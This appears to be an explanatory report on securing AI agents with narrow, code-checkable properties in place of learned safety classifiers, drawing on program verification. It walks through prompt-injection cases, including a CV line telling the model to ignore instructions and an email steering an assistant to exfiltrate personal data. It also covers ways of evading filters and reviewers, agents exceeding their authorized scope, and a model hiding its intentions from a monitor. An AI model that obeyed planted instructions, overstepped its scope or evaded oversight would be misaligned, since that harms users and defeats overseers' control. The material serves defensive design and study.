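# Replacing Learned Safety Judgments with Narrow Checkable Properties in AI Systems

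## How a checkable property takes the place of a safety judgment

Many controls on AI systems rely on a trained model to judge whether an action looks safe. Another kind of control replaces that judgment with a narrow property that ordinary program code can check, for instance that an email's recipient is on an approved list or that a booking is refundable. If the property holds, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the control blocks it, and the system has to do something else, often ask the user. Computer security has used such small, fixed checks since the 1970s, and engineers now apply them to AI models that browse the web, handle email and run commands for people.

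OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an attacker may try to trick ChatGPT into requesting a web address that contains the user's private data. The control checks whether an independent crawler has already found that exact address on the public web, rather than judging whether the site is trustworthy. If the crawler hasn't found it, the model has to look elsewhere, or the user gets a warning and decides whether to proceed.

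### Agents and prompt injection

An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. The model only produces text, and the software around it runs a loop. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) describes the steps: the model proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the task ends. Each request to act outside the model, such as fetching a page or sending an email, is a tool call.

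*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a cooking assistant as its running example. A user wants a healthy dinner recipe and the ingredients for it. The agent searches a recipe database, asks which dish the user prefers, checks the pantry and orders what is missing. Its choice at each step depends on the user's request, everything it has done and read during the task, and whatever it has stored from earlier sessions. Text from a stranger's recipe blog therefore enters the same computation as the user's words.

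Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker plants text in material an agent will read, so that the agent does something its user did not ask for. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a system that scores CVs for recruiters. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. Engineers can fix a similar weakness in databases by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent the attack.

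The planted text also need not look like an attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 email that reads like office correspondence about a restructuring. One of its action items is for the reader's AI assistant to submit an employee's name and address to an outside "compliance" system. The attack worked half the time in testing. Security engineers call this unauthorized transfer of private data to an outside party exfiltration.

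### What a learned judgment involves

The usual defense is a classifier, a model trained to label each action "allow" or "block". It typically scores how dangerous an action looks and blocks the action when the score passes a threshold. The classifier can raise a false alarm, which means blocking a harmless action, or make a miss, which means allowing a harmful one. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The classifier's verdict is a learned judgment, so its developers can measure how often it is wrong but cannot rule errors out.

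Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a classifier that guards a coding agent. Here a language model reviews the tool calls that simpler rules have not already cleared, and the wording of its instructions does the work of a threshold. In a quick first stage, with instructions to err towards blocking, it stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second stage then reasoned more carefully about whatever the first had flagged. False alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. (The miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so they are rough.)

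Two other measures describe the whole system, not just the check. Attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve their harmful effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a commissioned test with 720 injection attempts per model. The attack success rate was 5.83% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under its own automatic reviewer and zero for three Claude models under Anthropic's. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the system completes with the control in place. Both measures are needed because a system that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero but completes no legitimate tasks.

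The safety judgment is hard to get right because, as Siu and colleagues point out, the same command to delete a file can be a cleanup the user wanted or an act of sabotage. Telling them apart requires knowing whose words led the agent to act, where those words came from and whether the action serves the user's purpose. The paper defines idealized functions that would answer these questions, but doesn't claim that anyone can build them perfectly. Logs don't record which text caused the model to act, so a defender has to infer it from the workings of a neural network. OpenAI compares spotting a malicious input to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

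One option is to replace the question of whether an action is safe with a question whose answer is already on record. David C recommends that designers rely more on deterministic safeguards, which are fixed rules that limit what a system can do and involve no language model. Model-based review and fixed rules are both in current use. *Tether* (2026) describes many production agents as having a second language model review each command, and the alternative as a formal monitor that enforces an explicit policy.

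### The four parts of the design

A control based on a checkable property has four parts: a named harm, a property, a gate and a fallback. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes an experiment that contains all four. It studied customer-service agents at a simulated airline whose booking system carried out any well-formed request, including cancellations that the airline's policy forbade. The policy existed only as a document that the model was instructed to follow. The researchers put small programs between the agent and the booking system.

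The named harm is one specific bad outcome, here the cancellation of a reservation that the policy does not allow the customer to cancel. This is much narrower than "fraud" or "bad service". Being this precise takes work. David and colleagues consider an agent that a security firm hires out to test a client's website, under a letter permitting tests on "all subdomains" of the client's address. No program can enforce the letter until someone settles questions such as whether a subdomain counts if it points to another company's servers, and whether the agent may follow a redirect to a different address.

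A checkable property is a precise condition that a fixed procedure can test for each action. In the airline experiment, this procedure takes the tool's name, the details of the call and the current contents of the database, and returns either "allow" or "reject". The cancellation rule depends on the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip.

The gate checks every action before it takes effect. This check is reliable only if the facts it uses come from a source that neither the agent nor an attacker can change. In one of the airline tasks, the customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gate handled the task correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without it in at most 1 of 16. The gate's code read the database rather than the conversation, so the lie did not affect the check.

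For the same reason, a rule in the model's prompt is not a gate. It reaches the model in the same input as the hostile text, which can override it however carefully it is worded. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) therefore argues that the check must sit outside the model and that every path to the outside world must pass through it. Such a component is traditionally called a reference monitor, and it must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and open to review.

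Some of the facts a fixed check relies on may themselves be human or learned judgments. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor that verifies that an approval exists and then consumes it, so that it cannot be used twice. The monitor cannot establish whether the reviewer was right to approve, so its guarantee covers only the approval's existence and single use.

The fallback is what the system does when the property does not hold. *POLAR* (2026) implements it separately from the check, so the same verdict can lead to a refusal or a request for confirmation. Reddy and colleagues return the rejection to the agent with a reason, and the agent can make a new plan. *Sapien* (2026) does the same, on the grounds that sending blocked calls to the user shifts the burden of enforcement onto a human. The fallback does not affect which actions pass the check, but it determines the consequences of a false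 alarm and whether a harmful action stays blocked.

### Soundness, price and coverage

A little set notation makes the design easier to reason about. Consider all the actions an agent might propose, each together with the circumstances in which it proposes them. (The circumstances matter: under a budget of 10,000 web requests, the last permitted request and the one after it may be identical.) Let S be the set of actions that do not cause the named harm, and let P be the set of actions that have the property. The check is sound if

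P ⊆ S,

that is, if every action with the property is free of the named harm. A sound check has no misses for that harm. Its price is the set S \ P, the harmless actions that lack the property and go to the fallback anyway.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that blocks everything has an empty P and is therefore sound. It is harder to make P large while keeping it inside S, using only facts available at the moment of decision. *Kairos* (2026) explains that the two sets seldom coincide for agents because whether an action is authorized often depends on where information came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on what the user intended, which nobody can fully specify beforehand. A monitor that must release or refuse an action immediately will therefore make mistakes, and if it must be sound, those mistakes will be refusals of legitimate work.

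David and colleagues prove a soundness theorem for their security-testing agent and check its formal core with the proof assistant Lean. Suppose a web page contains hidden text telling the agent to send its findings to an attacker's server. The monitor compares the destination with the permitted scope, finds no match and blocks the request. The proof doesn't depend on why the agent made the request, so the theorem holds even if an attacker completely controls the model. It depends instead on the system around the model. Every action must go through the monitor, the monitor must receive an accurate description of the action, and nobody may have tampered with the monitor. The theorem doesn't cover secrets hidden in the timing of permitted requests or mistakes in the policy.

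A badly written rule gives the same wrong answer every time. As *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes, "determinism is not the same as correctness." Engineering choices can also limit the guarantee. Reddy and colleagues designed the airline gates to let a call through if the gates' own code crashes, which avoids extra false alarms but means the guarantee holds only while that code runs without error.

The terms "sound" and "complete" can confuse readers who move between fields. In program analysis, a sound tool usually means one that finds every violation, though it may also report some that could never occur. This report uses "sound" in the same way. The coding guidelines from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) reverse the terms, calling a tool "complete" if it misses no violations and "sound" if it raises no false alarms.

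Soundness also doesn't establish how much the named harm matters. Coverage is the share of relevant harms that the property rules out. The airline's cancellation rule could be flawless and still not stop an agent from revealing a passenger's address. Some designs aim for wider coverage by checking a more general property. Information-flow control, for example, labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness, carries the labels along as the agent works, and checks them before data leaves the system or influences an action.

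### Two senses of "weaker"

A checkable property guarantees less than safety, since it rules out one harm rather than all of them, but it is often stricter about which actions it allows. A fixed rule blocks any action that lacks the property, even a harmless one, whereas a classifier can pass an unfamiliar action because it detects nothing wrong.

The security-testing agent's check can reject safe requests and accept unsafe ones. Its contract allows only GET and HEAD web requests, which normally just retrieve information, so a harmless login that uses POST fails the check. A permitted request to a permitted server passes even if its contents carry an attack, because the contract does not cover what the contents mean.

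### A worked example

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 would cause the named harm. The property holds for 900 of the 990 harmless actions and for none of the harmful ones.

| Invented example | Passes the check | Goes to the fallback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions | 900 | 90 | 990 |
| Harmful actions | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

On these 1,000 actions, the check catches all 10 harmful ones. It also stops 90 of the 990 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of about 9.1%. Of its 100 interruptions, 10% are warranted, so whoever handles the fallback is looking at a harmless action nine times out of ten. The warranted share depends heavily on how common the harm is. If only one of the 1,000 actions were harmful and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the check would raise about 91 false alarms for one warranted stop, and the share would fall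 to roughly 1%.

Anthropic's two-stage classifier offers a rough comparison, although its error rates were measured on different actions and with a broader notion of harm. At those rates, it would stop about 8 of the 10 harmful actions in the invented case and miss one or two. It would also raise about 4 false alarms, so two thirds of its interruptions would be warranted. The property flags all 10 harmful actions but interrupts about 86 more harmless ones than the classifier would. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad the harm is and on what the fallback does with the harmful actions it receives. An automatic refusal would stop them all, but asking the user might not, since paid testers in Anthropic's study stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

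The share of blocks that are warranted varies widely, even within one system. Reddy and colleagues audited their airline rules by comparing each blocked call with the correct way of completing the task. All 161 blocks by the cancellation rule were warranted, but only 2 of the 42 blocks by a baggage allowance rule were. The test tasks tempt agents to break the policy, so everyday traffic would probably contain fewer violations and a smaller share of warranted blocks. The four rules together still raised utility from 29.6% to 42.0% of tasks with the small model GPT-4o mini. Nearly all of that gain came from the cancellation rule, because a forbidden cancellation would have made the task fail anyway.

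## What a trained classifier can and cannot guarantee

Theory and experience both suggest that engineers can't train a classifier that misses nothing, at least where someone is trying to fool it. If they could, they would have little use for narrow properties. For harms that don't involve such an adversary, a good classifier may be enough.

### Why judging by meaning is hard

A commonly recommended defense places a model between the agent and the outside world to classify incoming text as injection or ordinary content. OpenAI calls this "AI firewalling" and reports that it usually fails against fully developed attacks. The restructuring email described earlier suggests why. To detect that its claim of authorization is false, a firewall would need information that the email doesn't contain about which systems the company uses. OpenAI advises assuming that some manipulation will succeed and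 limiting the damage, much as a shop's software caps the refunds a customer-service worker can give.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes checking text for a pattern, such as a word from a list, from judging what the text means or does. Its first argument against judging by meaning uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. The theorem covers any property of what programs do, rather than how their code looks, that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has such a property. Behaving as malware is one of these properties, so no filter can correctly judge every program that a model might write.

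The theorem applies to idealized computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly hold for real ones, though detecting malware is hard on real machines too. The theorem also rules out only a filter that classifies every program correctly. A filter could still be right about most programs, or reject every program it can't show to be safe.

Their other result concerns text of limited length, so it doesn't assume an infinite machine. Suppose a user can have the model encode its answer with any reversible code, and the filter reads the output without knowing which code the user chose. Suppose too that the filter must forbid any encoded version of a forbidden text, because the recipient can decode it. For any permitted text x and any forbidden text y, some reversible code turns y into x. The filter must then forbid x as well, because x may be an encoded version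 of y. It therefore has to forbid everything or permit everything.

These are strong assumptions. The model has to apply arbitrary codes without mistakes, which the models of 2023 often couldn't do unaided. An attacker also rarely knows which outputs the filter permits, so can't easily pick a code that produces one. And the proof doesn't cover a filter that reads the request together with the output, as Anthropic's classifier does. Encoding still matters for agents, though, because an attacker can plant text that instructs an agent to scramble private data before sending it, and a filter that looks for recognizable secrets will then miss them. A check on the destination returns the same result however the agent encodes the data.

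### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Developers usually want a filter to use less compute than the model it protects. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that this limit can prevent the filter from recognizing harmful prompts. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, they construct a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

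The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. The attacker picks two large primes p and q, multiplies them to get n, and computes a secret key from

r^(2^t) mod n,

where r is a random number and t is large. Knowing p and q gives the attacker a shortcut, because the exponent can first be reduced modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). Anyone else has to square r over and over, t times in sequence, and extra processors don't help. The attacker encrypts a harmful request with this key. The encrypted request looks like random bits, and the attacker feeds those bits to a text generator in place of the random choices it normally makes between possible next words. The resulting prompt reads like any other. The model in the proof recovers the bits, does the t squarings, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without time for the squarings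 has nothing to find.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography, and that the filter cannot inspect the model's internals during use. It shows that such models are possible, not that any company has deployed one. Ball and colleagues concede that their model's behavior is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in computer security have often preceded real attacks. The theorem concerns prompts, whereas a gate on tool calls acts later, when the agent has to propose the harmful action itself and the hidden request may be obvious.

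Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem for outputs. For any model, they construct another of similar speed whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. Their definition of harm relies on an imaginary "oracle" that represents the outside world and can solve a puzzle that no efficient program can. This definition fits reasonably well for harms that emerge only later, such as a business plan that quietly steers a company away from certain clients. It fits much less well when an agent emails a customer's address to a stranger.

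These proofs apply to any filter that tries to decide whether text is harmful, whether it is a neural network or handwritten code. They don't apply to a checkable property such as whether an address is on a list, because checking it doesn't require interpreting a message. But narrow checks cover fewer harms, and Glukhov and colleagues describe one way to exploit this gap. An attacker can request a phishing email, a function that records keystrokes and a function that mails a file to a server, each in a separate conversation. Each piece has an innocent use, but the attacker can combine them into a program that steals passwords.

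Much simpler methods have broken real defenses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks adapted to each of 12 recent defenses succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

### How auto mode decides

The case for a learned judgment is that it can handle questions nobody has managed to write down as a rule. The best-documented example is auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for most users of its coding agent Claude Code in August 2026. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code repository. The agent deleted branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The agent's delete command would be the same whichever the user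 meant, so a rule about the command can't distinguish the two cases, but a model that reads the request might.

The classifier reviews shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and changes outside the project folder. Fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, without review. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip review, because the user can inspect them later in the version history. The classifier's quick first stage gives only a one-word answer. The second stage gets the same input except for the final instruction, so it can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

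That input consists of the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something by claiming, for example, that "the user implicitly approved it earlier". It also withholds the results of tool calls, because web pages and files can contain planted instructions. If a file contains an instruction to post the user's passwords to some address, the classifier receives only the agent's attempt to post them, which nothing in the user's request explains. A separate detector scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text. To succeed, an injection therefore has to get past the detector and then lead the agent to take an action that the classifier approves.

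If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, a classifier that doesn't see tool outputs can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. The reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does receive tool outputs and can also run read-only checks, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

Anthropic gives its classifier more than twenty rules about what to block and instructs it to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that if the check fails to return a verdict, Claude Code denies the action. The airline gates described earlier allow the action when their check fails. After repeated denials, auto mode prompts the user.

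### What the tests found

Anthropic tested auto mode itself in March 2026, and in August it published results from two outside firms, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs. Two academic teams have also tested it, in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

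| What the test used | Who ran it | Result for auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Anthropic | 0.4% false alarms |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized | Anthropic | 17% misses |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Anthropic | 5.7% misses |
| Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | Misses down from 12% to 7% after changes |
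| 72 injection scenarios, 10 runs each | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | No successes in 720 attempts on each of three models |
| 128 requests that leave the permitted scope unclear | Ji and colleagues | 81.0% misses |
| The same 128 requests, with newer software | Yang and colleagues | 54% misses (13 of 24) |

The 17% figure is based on so few real cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic examined the errors and found that the classifier had usually recognized the danger but had mistaken something the user said for consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

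Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks from its test, Anthropic changed the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. In that part of the test, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Anthropic attributes the gain mainly to giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public or private, a recorded fact that ordinary code can look up.

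The Trajectory Labs result is harder to credit to the classifier. With auto mode off and no other safeguard in its place, attacks on the latest Claude models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or two successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. The models themselves resisted nearly every attack, so the classifier had almost nothing left to catch. Trajectory Labs had also optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than against auto mode. There is some evidence from elsewhere that auto mode helps. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, but only with auto mode on.

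OpenAI's figures for Codex are broadly similar. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests from OpenAI staff. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions and 99.3% of synthetic injections across three attack categories. In their view, the design gives up determinism so that it can weigh intent and context.

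### When the request leaves out the rule

The two academic tests measured something different from Anthropic's and got worse results. Both used requests that deliberately leave out part of the user's wishes. One request, for example, asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying that only the user's own files should go. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to this change of workload. They also found that over a third of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which skip the classifier, and that agents sometimes edited a file to get the same effect as a command. Even a perfect classifier would have missed these edits because it never received them. Among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and flagged 31.9% of the harmless ones.

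Yang and colleagues found that the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned, so a checker could have applied it only by guessing.

Substituting a stronger model did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses dropped from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the 197 second-stage questions and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

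Adding a sentence to the request that stated the permitted scope worked far better. For example, the sentence might say that the agent may delete only files in the development area that belong to a named user and project. On the same actions, misses fell from 67% to 8% for Claude Code, from 92% to between 20% and 26% for Codex, and from 80% to 20% for Qwen Code. False alarms also fell, to 2% or 3%. When the agents themselves repeated the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. These sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which real users' instructions often won't be.

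Once someone has written such a sentence, however, most of the work of defining a checkable property is done, and a program with access to the ownership records could enforce it exactly. The classifiers still missed between 8% and 26%, partly because they lacked facts. With the scope stated, a common test procedure missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when the model couldn't read earlier tool outputs and 4% when it could. Some errors came from the judgment itself. In one run, the Codex reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorized and of medium risk but approved 16 of them. It nearly always cited limited or reversible damage, an exception that a fixed rule would not have made.

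### An error rate and a guarantee

Let m(x) be the probability that a check passes a harmful action x. A measured miss rate estimates the average of m(x) over a collection of actions that the testers chose. If a check is sound and its assumptions hold, m(x) = 0 for every action that causes the named harm, regardless of how often the action occurs or who is behind it.

The probability m(x) that a classifier misses a given action x can lie anywhere between zero and one, so an attacker may succeed just by repeating an attack that failed. Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code's checker three times on the same 24 out-of-scope actions, under the original requests, and counted 13, 10 and 16 misses.

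For accidents, the average miss rate is the right measure. Suppose an agent oversteps its instructions once in 10,000 actions and the classifier misses 17% of these cases. Roughly one action in 59,000 will then be a harmful one that gets through. The agent's mistakes aren't designed to exploit the classifier's weak spots, so this estimate should stay reasonably accurate while the agent and its work stay much the same. If the user can undo most of the damage, the classifier may be well worth using, especially since it interrupts only 0.4% of ordinary work. It also compares well with the paid testers, who let through most of the dangerous commands.

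An attacker, by contrast, looks for the action with the highest m(x), which is hard to estimate from the average. Even if none of n independent attempts succeeds, we can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/n. For 720 attempts, that limit is about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent attacks, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4%. Both limits apply only to the kinds of attack tested. At a success rate of 0.4%, an attacker who could make 500 independent attempts would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

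Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post on Anthropic's August results, draws the same line between accidents and deliberate injection. He accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but wants more independent confirmation of the zero. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests, using a malicious tool that sends out the user's data. Installing a tool that the documentation calls for is normal programming work, so he doubts that any version of auto mode could catch this. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that a researcher published a working attack on Opus 5 in auto mode later in August, but that it was outside the 72 scenarios and so doesn't contradict the zero.

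Anthropic tells users that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and OpenAI says its reviewer is "not a deterministic security guarantee". Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect fixes to enable such systems to provide firm guarantees.

The distinction matters most when an opponent can search for a failure and one failure is enough, as with a leaked password or a stolen customer database. The opponent could also be the agent itself. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions might write a request that looks harmless, or do damage where the reviewer never checks.

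## Which properties can be checked: lessons from program verification

A check that never misses a specified harm must reject every action it can't show to be free of that harm. Researchers in program verification, who prove facts about what software will do, have worked under this rule for decades because no procedure can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless.

### Why harmlessness is undecidable

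Glukhov and colleagues used Rice's theorem to argue against filters that judge meaning. The theorem's proof rests on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that applies it to the program's own code. The program would then stop if the answer was "runs forever" and loop forever if the answer was "stops", so either answer would be wrong.

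Now suppose someone has a tester that decides correctly, for every program, whether running it will ever delete the user's files. Take any program Q and any input x, and write a new program R that does two things in order:

1. simulate Q on x, with no access to the user's files;
2. delete the user's files.

R deletes the files exactly when Q stops on x, so the tester's verdict on R would also settle whether Q stops on x. Turing showed that no algorithm can always settle that, so the tester can't exist. Putting "email the user's passwords to a stranger" in step 2 instead shows that no tester can exist for that harm either.

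A tester can still catch every harmful program if it may reject some harmless ones. One such tester uses the rule "accept a program only if it contains no instruction that deletes files", which ordinary code can apply by reading the program from top to bottom. The rule is sound if files can't disappear in any other way and the program can't rewrite itself or load more code. It rejects R even when Q runs forever and the deletion never happens. No checker can compute membership of S, the set of harmless programs, so this one computes membership of a smaller set P inside S. Computer scientists call this conservative approximation.

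*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a rule of this kind that operating systems were already using. The BSD Packet Filter let applications run small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, to pick out the network packets they wanted. A program that never stopped would have hung the machine, so the kernel accepted only programs in which every jump goes forward. Such a program must stop because it runs each instruction at most once, and the kernel can check the rule by looking at the jump targets. However, the rule also excludes every program with a loop, even one that always stops after ten rounds.

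### What a monitor can enforce

A gate on an agent's tool calls checks one step at a time during the run, so it doesn't have to predict what the agent will do. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which policies a monitor can enforce if it observes only the steps so far and can only stop the run.

Write ok(s) for "the policy accepts the run s". Schneider derives three conditions:

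- The policy must judge each run on its own. The system complies if ok(s) holds for every run s, with no comparison between runs.
- Later steps can't repair a violation. If ok(t) is false for an unfinished run t, it is false for every continuation of t. The run might end at t, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that something later will put it right.
- Every violation shows after finitely many steps. If ok(s) is false, then ok is already false for some finite beginning of s.

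Policies that meet all three are safety properties, a term from Leslie Lamport's 1977 work for requirements that some "bad thing" never happens. The term is technical and covers any such requirement, important or trivial, including "the agent never sends more than five emails."

Schneider specifies such policies with security automata, which are small state machines that track a program as it runs and stop it when its next step matches no allowed transition. His first example forbids sending a message after reading a file. The version below applies only to files listed as secret.

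| Current state | Next action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No secret read | Anything except reading a secret file | Allowed, same state |
| No secret read | Read a secret file | Allowed, state becomes "secret read" |
| Secret read | Anything except sending | Allowed, same state |
| Secret read | Send a message | No permitted move, so the run stops |

Here are two runs of an office agent under this automaton, with the state after each step in brackets.

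| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send a colleague a question (no secret read) | Read the payroll file (secret read) |
| 2 | Read the payroll file (secret read) | Save a summary to disk (secret read) |
| 3 | Save a summary to disk (secret read) | Send "I'm running late" (stopped) |

Run A finishes. The monitor stops run B, although the message contains nothing from the payroll file. The automaton records only whether the agent has read a secret file, and that isn't enough to tell this message from a leak.

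A more exact policy would be that no information from the file may influence the message. That policy fails Schneider's first condition, because checking it requires knowing what the agent would have sent if the file had been different, and a monitor can't determine that from a single run. The monitor can only enforce a stricter policy that implies the one the user wants. Labels that follow data through an agent's work, discussed in a later section, allow a closer approximation.

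The rule also applies only to actions that its definition of "send" covers. Schneider points out that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the automaton has to recognize every one. For example, an agent can send the payroll figures by fetching a web address that contains them.

Monitors that run together enforce all of their policies, so engineers can get wider coverage by combining narrow rules. False alarms also accumulate, because an action has to satisfy every rule.

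### Why "the task gets done" falls outside

No monitor of this kind can enforce "the agent eventually finishes the task". While the task is unfinished, the agent might still finish it later, so no finite beginning of the run shows a violation and the third condition fails. Computer scientists call such requirements liveness properties. Schneider's example is a shop that must deliver goods after taking a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the shop from doing anything else before it delivers, but the shop can still choose to do nothing, and stopping it would not get the goods delivered.

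Adding a deadline to a requirement can make it a safety property that a monitor still can't enforce. "No customer waits more than 60 seconds" is a safety property because a violation is detectable at second 61, but a monitor can't prevent the violation by stopping the program, since the clock keeps running. If the limit is 60 program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before step 61, although this doesn't help the customer.

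A monitor can return a refusal to the agent so that the agent can try something else, as the airline gates did. According to Schneider, this helps with utility but doesn't let the monitor enforce more policies. Monitors that can also insert or replace actions can enforce more, and the backup controllers described later are of this type.

### Letting the untrusted side find the proof

Monitoring costs time at every step, and stopping a program halfway can do damage of its own. The alternative is to establish before the run that no violation can occur. This seems to lead back to the undecidable question, but it doesn't if someone else has to supply the argument. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), describes how a computer can safely run a program from a stranger when the program arrives with a mathematical proof that it obeys the rules:

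1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. It states which operations the program may perform, under what conditions, and what the program can take for granted when it starts.
2. The producer derives a logical formula from the finished program by a fixed procedure. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The producer finds a proof of the formula, by whatever means, and sends it along with the program.
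4. The receiver derives the formula again from the program it received and checks that the proof is a valid proof of that formula.
5. If so, the receiver runs the program at full speed with no further checks.

Necula and Lee work through a small case. A kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both, but may write the data word only if the tag isn't zero. The program in question adds one to the data and writes the result back after testing the tag. Its formula says that, for every permitted starting state,

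the tag is readable, the data is readable, and (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ the data is writable).

These facts follow almost directly from what the policy lets the program assume, so the proof is short. If the author forgets to test the tag, the procedure derives "the data is writable" with no condition attached. The policy doesn't imply this, so no valid proof exists and the kernel rejects the program.

The receiver does not need to trust the producer. If an attacker changes the program in transit, its formula will normally change and the proof will no longer match. If the attacker changes both the program and the proof so that the proof still checks, the new program also obeys the policy. The receiver does have to trust the policy, the procedure that derives the formula, and the proof checker. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C code and checked the proof in this example in 1.4 milliseconds.

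They also wrote four packet filters, which ran about ten times faster than the BSD equivalents because the kernel didn't have to interpret them or check each memory access. After about 1,200 packets, a little over a second of traffic on their network, one of the filters had saved as much time as it took to check its proof.

This works because finding a proof and checking one are different problems. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is harmless, but a short program can check whether each line of a given proof follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. The code's producer has to find the proof, and may fail even when the program is safe. Necula and Lee's prover sometimes could not complete a proof until a programmer added another fact about arithmetic. For a program with loops, someone also has to supply invariants, which are statements that remain true on every pass.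 Necula doubted that proving finished programs this way would work for software of realistic size, and hoped instead for compilers that produce the proof as they translate the code.

The design carries over to AI because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the proof was found. If the prover has a bug or a language model writes nonsense, the worst outcome is a rejected program.

### The eBPF verifier

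eBPF, the most heavily used descendant of the BSD Packet Filter, is a system for loading small programs into the Linux kernel to handle network traffic, monitor performance or enforce security rules. Before a program runs, a component called the verifier decides whether to accept it. Unlike Necula's receiver, the verifier gets no proof, so it has to do all the analysis itself, within a fixed limit on computation.

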